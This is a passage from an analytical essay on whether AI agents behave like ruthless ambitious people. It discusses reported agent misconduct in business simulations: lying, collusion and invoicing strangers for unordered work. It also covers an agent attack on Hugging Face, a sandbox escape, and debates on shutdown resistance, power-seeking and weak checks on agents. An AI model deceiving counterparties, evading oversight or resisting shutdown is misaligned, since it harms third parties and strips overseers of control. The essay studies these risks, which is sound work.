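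An agent's odds of sending a misaligned email rose by a factor of 1.65 when it was replying to one, and by a factor of 1.58 when it was running low on stock. If 10% of its emails would otherwise be misaligned, either circumstance would raise the share to about 15%. People would probably recognise both patterns from their own working lives. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that strong models targeted weak ones.

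Petersson, one of the study's researchers, is from Andon Labs, which owns the simulation. The researchers searched the agents' instructions for words related to deception and collusion, and report that nothing in them encouraged or discouraged misconduct. But that search would miss "whatever it takes", a phrase that could easily encourage an agent to bend the rules.

### Greed, obedience or poor judgement?

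These results could come from a drive to acquire, from obedience to an extreme instruction, or from poor judgement about what would work and what was acceptable. More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and different cases seem to have different explanations.

A drive to acquire is the hardest to establish here because every agent had been told to make money. An agent that hoards cash in Vending-Bench is doing its task. Opus 5's unrequested wholesale business and Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies go beyond hoarding cash, since they involve power over competitors, but both would also help raise the final balance. In the trials with real money, most agents showed little drive to acquire anything, and slept or left most of their capital in the bank.

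Obedience explains more of the agents' behaviour, since their instructions put profit first and often said nothing about how to get it. The pricing experiments also show that small changes in wording can have large effects. But obedience can't explain everything. GPT-6 Astra didn't lie in a benchmark where other models did. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, though a model determined to do whatever it takes should have considered it. *Position* found that pricing agents told to *minimise* profit still made a small one on average. Models evidently bring habits of their own to the task, and training may have reinforced some of the bad ones, as it reinforced reward hacking in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

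Some agents may also have thought their conduct was harmless because they knew they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers weren't real. Most of us don't think badly of someone who bluffs at poker, and lying to a simulated wholesaler might be no worse. That defence doesn't apply to the Qwen agent, which sent its invoices to real people. It also requires agents to reliably tell simulations from reality, which Claude Mythos 5 failed to do in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

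Billing strangers for things they never ordered was morally terrible, but it may have made financial sense, apart from the agent's failure to foresee that Bottleneck Labs would stop it. Few people pay such invoices, but if one recipient in a hundred had paid, the expected income from invoices worth $12,350 would have been $123.50, a good return for an agent that started with $300. The main risks would have been complaints, a closed account and a ruined reputation, none of which matters much to a business that lasts three days.

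Incompetence is probably not the main cause of misconduct, because more capable models would then behave better, and Li and colleagues found no such trend. The GPT models got worse in one respect, as GPT-6 Sol was the first of them that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Poor judgement explains the tungsten cubes, the payments to scammers and the prices that hurt both customers and sellers more convincingly than it explains misconduct.

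We should also be careful about inferring agents' motives from what they write. *Position* reports that adjusting the DeepSeek model's internal activity could move its profit gain from 0.013 to 0.781, but another model that read the agents' reasoning rated it about equally suggestive of collusion throughout. A quotation about "plausible deniability" is good evidence that a model can represent what it is doing as wrong, but much weaker evidence of why it did it.

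### What would people do?

None of these experiments included a group of people working under the same conditions, so we can't say whether the agents were more ruthless than human founders would have been. One misleading email in eight might be normal among people who are competing for the same customers and know they are in a simulation. We also can't compare the agents directly with the founders that researchers study, because those founders mostly risk their own money and expect to meet their customers again.

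A fair comparison would give people and agents the same starting money, tools, time and information about whether the customers were real. The people would need to come from more than one group, since students playing for a small prize might behave differently from experienced business owners. Their pay would depend on the final balance, so that they had a reason to care about it. Researchers would count the same things for everyone, including lies, cartels, unpaid refunds and invoices for work nobody ordered.

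The instructions should vary too. Some participants might be told to do whatever it takes, others to make a profit honestly, and others to earn $1,000 and then stop. If people and agents both lied much more under the first instruction, the instruction would be the main cause. If agents lied under all three and people did not, the more likely cause would be how developers trained the agents. The best evidence of a drive to acquire would be an agent that understood the $1,000 limit but kept finding reasons to earn more, especially if most people stopped at the limit.

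## Does the fear of ruthless AI merely describe the people who build it?

Without experiments like that, nobody can say how closely AI agents resemble ambitious people. Some critics suspect that people in the technology industry see a resemblance because they are picturing themselves. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the best-known version of this charge in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017).

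Chiang begins with an example from Elon Musk. An AI whose job is to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, until it decides that the best plan is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang replies that every technology startup wishes it could do the same, since startups hope to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors until they have a monopoly. He doesn't set out his argument step by step, but it seems to go like this:

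1. In the scenarios that technologists fear, an AI pursues one goal without limit, ignores the damage and accepts no outside control.
2. Technology companies already behave like this, and the people who run them admire it.
3. A superintelligent AI could just as well take any other form.
4. So technologists probably imagine this form because it is familiar to them.
5. So their fear is not a sign of a real threat.

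Chiang could be right about companies but still be wrong about AI, or draw the wrong conclusion from a correct account of where the fear comes from. He thinks the fear is sincere. If warnings about AI were meant to distract us from what technology companies are doing, he says, we would expect the loudest ones to come from Mark Zuckerberg, but Zuckerberg was rather complacent.

### Where the fear comes from

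Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that superintelligent AI's resemblance to companies is no evidence against dangerous AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. Alexander thinks companies and superintelligent AI would resemble each other because both relentlessly pursue one measure of success and neglect the other things people value.

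Alexander, a psychiatrist, is wary of accusing people of projection, or attributing their own traits to others. When a patient says that her husband hates their children, an amateur may decide that she secretly hates them herself, and then be shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander also points out that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming and that some awful things happen in Hollywood, but those things are not evidence about the climate.

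Where a belief comes from can still affect how much weight we give to the people who hold it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous in this way, and that 80% of technologists would fear it if it were. If 80% would fear it even if it weren't, learning that one of them is afraid should leave your estimate at 10%. If only 20% would fear a danger that wasn't real, your estimate should rise to about 31%. So if Chiang is right about where the fear comes from, we shouldn't worry just because Musk does. This doesn't affect the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom, because we can check them without trusting anybody's instincts.

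Alexander disputes the history too. He traces the theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and says Silicon Valley became interested later. Chiang could answer that the idea caught on in Silicon Valley because it felt familiar there. That might explain Musk's interest, but not why philosophers and scientists elsewhere had already taken it seriously.

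Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using the fear of AI to criticise capitalism. This is mostly fair, since Chiang says he is far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. But Chiang also presents his explanation as a reason to doubt that the threat is real, which requires an argument about AI itself.

### Genies, mathematicians and insight

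Chiang's main argument about AI itself is that superintelligence is so vague that we could imagine it in "almost any form with equal justification". It might be a kindly genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends its time proving theorems too abstract for people to understand.

If instrumental convergence holds, even an AI mathematician that cared only about theorems would have a use for everybody else's computers. One of Alexander's readers added that a harmless mathematician in one laboratory wouldn't stop another laboratory from building something worse. The genie is a better example for Chiang because its goal includes our welfare, but somebody would have to give it that goal and get it right.

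Thorstad's and Gallow's objections help Chiang, since they suggest that "almost any goal" doesn't imply "almost certainly a takeover". His claim was also more reasonable in 2017, when nobody knew how developers would train a general-purpose AI. Developers now reward agents for finishing tasks, which gives us some reason to expect some forms of AI more than others.

Chiang also argues that the strawberry picker lacks insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He finds it odd that an AI could solve problems no human can, yet never do something most adults have done. But an agent that steps back still needs a standard for judging its plan. If the strawberry picker cares only about strawberries, it can reflect at length and still conclude that the plan is excellent. An agent may also see that a plan is wrong and carry on, as some did in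 the attack on Hugging Face. Chiang says something similar about companies, whose managers are presumably capable of insight but get no reward for using it.

### Alpha males and a coffee robot

Other critics blame human nature rather than capitalism. Psychologist Steven Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) argues that gloomy forecasts "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. He attributes history's despots to natural selection in one species of primate, and he found it telling that few forecasters imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", without wishing to dominate anyone. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), he added that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors".

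Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They say intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Orangutans are very intelligent but mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

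This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would want an empire because Cortés did, but it is less convincing as a general reassurance. The fact that natural selection can produce a survival instinct doesn't show that nothing else can. Language models might also pick up some of an alpha male's habits by imitation, even though they have no testosterone.

Stuart Russell raised a different objection when LeCun posted the article on Facebook, in an exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell describes a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button. For example, if the coffee is worth 100 and the person has a 1% chance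 of switching the robot off, leaving the person alone is worth 99 and pressing the button is worth 100. Like Omohundro's chess robot, this robot would resist being switched off without fearing death.

Russell is right about the robot he describes. His argument applies to a real agent only if the agent chooses its actions by comparing their results and understands that someone might switch it off. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous in this way. Developers trained a system in advance, and it then did its task without further reference to the objective. That objection is weaker now that agents make and revise plans as they work, although some of what they do may still be habit.

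Resisting must also remove more risk for the agent than it creates. Zador pointed out that a robot can expect people to retaliate if it attacks them. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that other people would destroy the robot before it got the coffee, the plan would be worth only 95, and the robot would leave the person alone. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid.

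To have a reason to protect itself, the agent must also have work left to do. LeCun noted that the robot no longer has that reason once it has delivered the coffee, but an agent with a five-year project would have it for five years.

Finally, the agent must not care enough about the damage from resisting to be deterred by it. LeCun thought developers could easily make the agent care by adding safeguards to the objective, and compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. In the example, a penalty of 5 for harming a person would be enough, because pressing the button would then be worth 95. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door, which keeps the person away from the switch without harming anyone, the penalty doesn't apply. Locking the door is worth 100, so the robot does it.

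Russell and Pinker argued about this in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Pinker said that even a car is designed with several goals, which is why it has brakes and a muffler, and that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be stupid rather than superintelligent. Russell replied that a list of goals still amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and that designers will always leave something out. For example, nobody thinks to list the colour of the sky among the things they value, but many of us would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

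Russell also called the will to dominate a straw man, saying he knew of no serious thinker on these risks who considered it the problem. But Pinker had separately addressed the worry about side effects, so the two disagreed mostly about how likely engineers were to make mistakes that caused them. Russell didn't think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because he expected early warnings.

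OpenAI's long-running model, which got around its sandbox to post a result, partly supports Russell, because it treated a restriction as an obstacle without being given a drive to dominate. But it was trying to finish a task, not to avoid being switched off, so the case doesn't show that real agents meet all the conditions of the coffee example.

### Companies with the wrong objective

LeCun told Russell that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had changed its objective because it was the wrong one, so capable people had already put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users.

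LeCun thought this was unremarkable. Laws, contracts and incentives all have unforeseen effects, and people correct them when they notice. He and Russell agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and disagreed mainly about whether people could always correct a bad one in time. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, worried that more powerful agents would more easily exploit a faulty objective and would do more harm before anyone reacted.

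Russell's larger example is the fossil fuel industry. He uses the computer scientist Danny Hillis's argument that a company can behave like an algorithm that maximises profit, even if everyone who works there cares about other things. Russell says that fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming decades ago, planned for it and outwitted the rest of us. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. These explanations are compatible, because a profit objective leaves out damage that nobody pays for. But Pinker's explanation doesn't require superhuman cunning, so the example is better evidence that narrow objectives do harm than that those who pursue them can outwit everyone.

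Chiang and Russell see much the same resemblance between companies and the AI that technologists fear, but Chiang thinks it explains where the fear comes from, while Russell thinks it is a reason to take the fear seriously. If Chiang is right that companies pursue growth without regard for the consequences, then a group of ordinary, decent people can act that way, which makes it harder to dismiss the same behaviour in a machine as fantasy.

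### What buyers pay for

Pinker had expected a lack of demand to protect us from ruthless AI. In 2015 he thought there would probably never be a sustained economic motive to build AI that matched the human mind, and in 2018 he called the idea "commercially dubious". In the 2020 debate he pointed out that his iPhone did nothing to stop him from dropping it in the toilet. He said engineers could make a phone that whined and disobeyed as its battery ran down, but "we wouldn't buy one."

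He is probably right about the phone. But customers do pay for agents that keep working when something goes wrong, and companies train agents accordingly. This suggests a stronger version of Chiang's idea. Training agents to satisfy buyers may also produce deception or disregard for rules, which neither the buyers nor the companies asked for. If so, ruthless agents would resemble ruthless companies because commercial pressure had shaped both. One of Alexander's readers made a similar argument in 2018, that a very powerful AI would most likely be built by corporations that cared about almost nothing except money.

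This version doesn't require the founders of AI companies to be ruthless, because a gentle founder with the same customers would have the same reasons to reward finished work. It fits Chiang's complaint that capitalism makes people replace their own judgement with "whatever the market decides" much better than it fits his remarks about the attitudes of billionaires. It also reverses his conclusion, because the resemblance becomes a reason to take the threat seriously. According to NAB Amplify, Chiang himself remains unconvinced that AI will develop its own goals and stop us from turning it off, and instead thinks it is dangerous because it increases the power of capitalism.

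In the most direct test, El and Zou (2025, *Moloch's Bargain*) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the model learned to write more like the winning pitch. El and Zou did the same with election messages and social media posts. The table shows how often another model found a problem in the messages before and after training with a method that also taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts.

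| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

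Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The models learned to write whatever the audience preferred, though nobody rewarded lying itself. The audience saw only the messages, so it had no way to catch a false claim. Companies would also have a reason to train models this way, since real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

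Some of the increases are tiny, though. Qwen misrepresented about 13 of 1,024 products after training, compared with 9 before, which could easily be chance. Its sales performance also hardly improved, beating the untrained version only 50.5% of the time. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. But Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation, so greater popularity doesn't always come with less honesty. The experiment also used short messages from small models and didn't measure persistence or the gathering of resources.

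Commercial aims can also affect a model after its training. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models from eight companies to review documents for a fictional manufacturer. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the company's safety coordinator said they were still below the reporting threshold. Telling the models to maximise profitability made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept this kind of reassurance. The share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%.

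In a follow-up with four of the models, a profit goal raised acceptance by 8.3 points and a safety goal by only 0.6, which could be chance. But "sound business judgment" raised it by 7.2 points and profit combined with safety by 6.4, so the models may have been responding to business language in general rather than to greed. Models from different companies also responded differently. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't shift at all. All three companies sell AI to businesses, so that evidently doesn't force a company to build a model that shifts this way.

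Buyers also want traits besides persistence, such as the helpfulness that may have made the shopkeeper in Project Vend a pushover. If customers can see misconduct and will leave over it, commercial pressure should make agents more honest. That pressure is more likely to make agents ruthless when the customer sees only the finished task and the misconduct harms someone else.

A developer could test this properly by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks, rewarding one only for finishing and the other also for following rules and admitting when a task was impossible. Researchers could then give both copies new tasks that don't mention profit and record how often each deceived people or took access it didn't need. If the copy rewarded only for finishing behaved much worse, and the gap grew with more training, that would be good evidence that what companies choose to reward can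 make agents ruthless. If both copies behaved alike, this explanation would lose most of its support.

The developer's reasons for choosing those rewards need a separate test. A university or a government might also reward agents only for finishing, because finished tasks are easy to count. If its agents were as ruthless as a company's, we would have to blame their training, and capitalism would be at most one of several reasons for training them that way.

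## How do AI agents differ from driven people, and do the same checks restrain them?

Developers choose what to reward an AI agent for, and users tell it what to do, whereas nobody has that much control over a founder's ambitions. Agents differ from driven people in several other ways, not all of which make agents safer, because much of what restrains ambitious people depends on traits that agents may lack.

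### Assigned goals and nothing to lose

An agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, and the goal lapses when the task ends. An agent that has booked someone's flight has no reason to go on to a larger goal. Cortés is a poor comparison for such an agent because he invaded Mexico without permission and would probably have stayed interested in conquering it even if the governor had given him other work.

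Assigned goals make an agent less likely to seek power for itself, but more useful to a person who wants power. A founder can refuse instructions that conflict with her own plans, and an agent without such plans has one less reason to refuse. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses. He writes that if the geniuses simply followed instructions they would be "essentially a country of mercenaries", and worries that terrorists or a dictator could use them.

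An agent has no career, body or fortune. This removes many of the reasons people have for gathering money, such as providing for old age and children, but it also removes reasons for caution. The expert founders in Sarasvathy's study risked only what they could afford to lose. That rule would not limit an agent, which has nothing of its own to lose.

An agent often has nothing at stake except its task, so once the task looks hopeless, it has almost nothing left to give up. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) quotes the words "Sacrifice rational" from the log of an agent in the Hugging Face incident. That agent needed much less devotion to reach that conclusion than a person would have.

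Persistence tells us less about an agent than about a person. A founder who pitches to forty investors gives up her evenings and possibly her marriage, so we can infer that she wants the company very much. An agent's fortieth attempt is no more tiring than its first, so we can't infer a strong motive from it. The agent may still do more damage than the founder, because people abandon many bad projects out of exhaustion or boredom.

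Agents have limits too. They run out of computing budget, and OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Nine hours into a task, an agent may still be working as hard as ever but have lost track of the rules. It may also do a lot of work before anyone checks it. Amodei expects powerful AI to work roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so it could do 20 to 200 days of a person's work over a weekend.

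### Many copies of one agent

Amodei also expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a model at once. Ambitious people have to find others who share their aims or will work for pay. Cortés, for example, spent much of his campaign persuading allies. Copies of one model may need much less persuading to work together.

Copying also changes how trustworthiness varies across a workforce. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal. It will probably have about ten thieves, and 990 honest colleagues who might catch them. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of one agent, with a 1% chance that training made the model willing to steal, the expected number of thieves is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand.

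Large human conspiracies also tend to leak. If each of 50 plotters has an independent 5% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one will is 92%. If 50 copies of an AI agent all decide alike, the chance stays at 5%. Real copies aren't that uniform, because they have different prompts and see different things. A few of the agents that learned of the attack on Hugging Face refused to join it. Still, hundreds took part, and Wijk and colleagues found none that alerted a person.

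The same uniformity helps developers after they discover a fault. If they can correct the model, the correction applies to every copy, whereas a company can't quickly retrain all its overambitious managers.

### A character learned from human writing

Amodei uses the country of geniuses to convey how capable AI might become, and leaves the geniuses' motives open. One argument he rejects is that AI can't do anything dangerous unprompted, because developers train it to follow instructions. He answers that models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in ways nobody intended.

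Another argument holds that training must lead to power-seeking. Developers train a model on many tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns either to like power or to reason its way to seeking power in each task. It then treats the real world as one more task. Amodei objects that people have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He thinks those who don't build AI systems underestimate how often a neat story about training turns out to be wrong.

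The assumption he criticises most is that a model has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more psychologically complex. In his account, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text it first learns from. Later training mostly selects among these personas instead of creating a new goal, and can also teach the model *how* to do a task. A trainee surgeon, for example, learns to ask for consent as part of the operation, and doesn't work out each time whether asking would help the patient recover. If models learn methods in the same way, we can't conclude that they will seek power just because it is useful.

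This is a good reply to the claim that power-seeking is inevitable. Thorstad reached a similar conclusion by asking what follows from the usefulness of power, while Amodei relies on what his company has seen in its models. Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter, though, and enough reward training might override a persona. The agents in the Hugging Face incident kept promises and appealed to fairness with one another, but still attacked an outside company for a score. Their learned manners seem to have affected how they treated their teammates more than whether they joined the attack.

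If Amodei is right about personas, evidence about people becomes more relevant to AI agents, but it isn't obvious which people, because a model learns from written characters, many of them fictional. Research shows that persistent people tend to be conscientious, but novels contain many persistent villains. Amodei worries that stories about AI rebelling might shape models' expectations about their own behavior. He also worries that a model might have a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

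Amodei's own fear is more general. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and some of these behaviours will be focused and persistent, and some destructive. A model might decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is in a video game and has to beat every other player. Neither would be a bid for power in the usual sense. Amodei considers the risk real and hard to deal with, though he doesn't think disaster is inevitable, or even that it can be shown from first principles to be probable. This position is easier to defend than the one he attacks because it doesn't need any particular story to be true, but it also gives us much less idea what to look for.

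### Bids for power that can't succeed

We usually expect a person who can carry out the difficult parts of a plan to have some sense of whether the whole plan will work. AI agents may lack that sense. In 2026, AI models solved major open problems in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.2 lost money on all five of the small businesses it started.

In *Misguided power-seeking*, Brad Taylor (2026) thinks this unevenness could lead AI agents to try to seize power when they have no chance of succeeding. The usual scenarios concern rational power-seeking, in which an AI tries to gain power because it has at least a plausible chance of getting it. Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI faces much more complicated trade-offs if takeover isn't easy. That is reassuring about weaker agents, as long as they can tell that they would fail.

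Taylor doubts that they can. Models do very well at small, self-contained tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but are bad at judging how much an action would contribute to a larger plan. In a hypothetical case, an agent might competently break into a power company's computers as the first step in a plan to control a country. The plan would fail because its later steps make no sense, but the break-in would already have caused a blackout.

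Carlsmith's comparison of plans shows how overconfidence can lead an agent to make a bid for power that is bound to fail. Suppose that, after subtracting its dislike of the means, the agent values a successful bid at 100. It values a failed bid at −50 and its best ordinary plan at 20. The true chance of success is zero, so the bid is worth −50. But if the agent believes the chance is 60%, it values the bid at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50, or 40. That is more than the 20 it expects from the ordinary plan, so it goes ahead with the bid.

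Taylor adds that reward training and learned personas can make a model seek power for its own sake. This half of the argument is more speculative, for the same reasons as Turner's version, but the conclusion doesn't entirely depend on it, because overconfidence was enough in the example. The other half has better evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed great skill in pursuing information they didn't need about a scorer they had misunderstood. They weren't trying to take over anything, but their plan was hopeless in much the way Taylor describes.

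Taylor concludes that there is a dangerous period before AI becomes capable enough for a takeover attempt to be rational. Its length depends on how quickly agents' judgement catches up with their skills. This could take a while, because a computer can check within minutes whether a hack worked, but it may take five years to find out whether a five-year plan was sensible. Taylor recommends paying more attention to limiting agents' options, because an agent that can't tell its plan is hopeless won't be deterred from trying it.

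### "Brave comrades"

The differences between agents and people also affect how to describe what agents do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the Hugging Face incident as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations". Axios highlighted his references to "brave comrades" and to an AI "delighted" by the "underground brotherhood" it had built. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who has argued that AI will never be conscious, accused Patel of confusing a program with a person.

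According to Gizmodo, Seth worried that this language might distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and persuade some of them that agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Patel added a defence of his wording to the essay. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sided with Seth and said he would prefer something closer to an official crash report. He sees the incident mainly as a failure of ordinary engineering.

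Seth and Haldar are right that dramatic language can shift attention from the company to the machine. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) extends the complaint to politics, arguing that the AI industry habitually reads intentions into whatever models do. Salvaggio's examples include Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who thought the models had broken into Hugging Face as part of a strategy to learn how OpenAI would grade them. But Wijk and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from the agents' written reasoning, so Coxon's description may be accurate even if it is politically convenient for somebody.

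The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a debate in which interpretations range from an early machine civilisation to an ordinary security failure. There are more than 70,000 messages and files, too many for the human investigators to read, which makes it easy to tell stories that support either view.

Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human words to predict what an agent will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the agent as human in every respect. Cheung points out that the strong kind can make people too relaxed as well as too alarmed. For example, someone might assume that an agent wouldn't go to great lengths over a silly test because no person would.

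Cheung takes the meaning of "want" from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who breaks the risk of extinction from AI into three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(*W*) × P(*K* | *W*) × P(*A* | *K*, *W*)

*W* is the claim that AI wants anything at all, *K* the claim that our deaths are among the things it wants, and *A* the claim that it could cause them. Gowers puts P(*W*) at "basically 100%", but he means only that AI behaves in ways we can reasonably think of as fulfilling aims, not that it feels urges. Accepting his figure doesn't commit anyone to a high overall probability. If someone puts the second probability at 1% and the third at 10%, the overall probability is 0.1%. The word "wants" affects the estimate only if it leads people to make assumptions about what else the AI wants.

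Sean Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, is more enthusiastic. He argues that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as random text generators, because they learn from human text and developers deliberately give them a personality. This has some support, since many agents on the message board treated one another as the word "loyal" would predict. But a judge of human character would not have predicted how much a model's conduct could change with its standing instructions and software. We can use human words as guesses about behaviour, and should drop the ones that predict it badly. "Delighted", for example, predicts very little about what an agent will do next. Even a word that predicts well is not evidence that the agent feels anything.

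### Law and punishment

Most ambitious people never become conquerors, partly because other people would stop them. The threat of punishment deters someone who expects to be around for it and cares about what they would lose. A founder who commits fraud risks losing her company, her savings and her freedom, while an agent may risk only the task it is doing.

Suppose a fraud is worth 100 if it works, and an honest alternative is worth nothing. If the fraud were exposed, the founder would lose 600 and the agent would lose 50. The table shows the fraud's average value to each of them.

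| Chance of exposure | Founder | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 85 |
| 20% | −40 | 70 |
| 70% | −390 | −5 |

The founder would be indifferent between fraud and honesty if one fraud in seven were exposed, but for the agent the figure is two in three. This assumes that neither has scruples and that both correctly estimate their chances of being exposed.

Courts can still punish the people behind an agent. Developers and users have money and careers to lose, so the threat of a large fine gives them a reason to train the agent better or supervise it more closely. The threat works less well if they can't foresee what the agent will do, or if nobody can trace the harm to them. Developers can also make a penalty part of the agent's task, as Garra did by making pricing agents pay expected damages. But those agents were trying to maximise profit, and a fine wouldn't deter an agent whose only goal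 was to pass a test.

### Reputation

People worry about their reputations because they expect to need other people's trust later. The agent that invoiced strangers had very little reason to worry, because its trial lasted only three days. An agent can also change its name more easily than a person, who would have to abandon friends and qualifications to take on a new identity. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 made up new people.

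A model's brand has a lasting reputation. If one copy cheats a customer, buyers may distrust every other copy, so a developer has more to lose from one agent's misconduct than an employer usually has from one employee's. This gives the developer a strong incentive to prevent misconduct, but the incentive affects the agent only through training. It also depends on customers finding out and caring even when the victim was someone else.

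### Contracts and pay

Employment contracts rely on employees wanting what the employer offers and believing they will get it. They also leave much unsaid, because both sides expect some common sense and good faith. An AI agent has no use for a salary unless money helps with its task. But if training has made it want high scores, its developer can offer those at almost no expense.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AI systems that seek whatever gets them rewarded or kept in use. The company that runs them can often satisfy them with very little, but so can anyone else. Another AI or a person trying to take power might therefore easily win them over, perhaps without even getting inside the company. Employees can be bribed too, but an employee has a pension and a reputation to lose, and will want a lot of money to risk them. An agent with nothing else at stake might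 change sides for a slightly better offer.

### Conscience

Conscience is the only one of these checks that works when nobody will find out. It requires a person to dislike wrongdoing in itself. Byrnes traces this dislike to social instincts that AI systems don't have, while on Amodei's account a model could learn it from human writing. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. A few agents refused to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but others wrote down their objections and then carried on.

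An agent may not need a human conscience, though. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AI systems with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He disagrees with a central argument in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

A bank could trust two clerks with the cash drawer if one thinks stealing is wrong and the other finds used banknotes disgusting. But it shouldn't put the second clerk in charge of electronic transfers, where his disgust wouldn't keep him from stealing. Carlsmith's argument suggests that the bank doesn't need to change his motive if it knows which jobs the motive makes safe. However, developers can't fully test an agent beforehand in the situations that matter most, such as one in which it really could seize control of something important. Human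 motives have the same weakness to some extent, since plenty of people behave well until they get real power, but we have much more experience of how people change.

### Dismissal

Of all the checks on ambitious people, dismissal ought to transfer best to AI agents. A person who is dismissed has to leave and can't easily get back in. Robert Moses made himself very hard to dismiss by writing his powers into contracts with bondholders, but an agent has no contract or union to protect it. Its user can normally stop it in the middle of a task, and its developer can withdraw the model altogether.

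Stopping an agent still has weaknesses as a check. An agent with unfinished work may have a reason to resist, as Russell's coffee robot does, although some of the agents on the message board ended their own runs when the group asked. Stopping one agent may also achieve little if another picks up its notes, as the most active coordinator in the Hugging Face incident did when it began. Someone also has to notice a reason to stop the agent.

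An organisation can also come to depend on an agent so much that it is reluctant to stop it. Moses got his way for years by threatening to resign, because governors didn't believe they could manage without him. An agent wouldn't have to make threats, because managers who have handed a company's accounts, purchasing and customer service to one model will hesitate to switch it off even when they suspect something is wrong.

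### Two proposals from Microsoft

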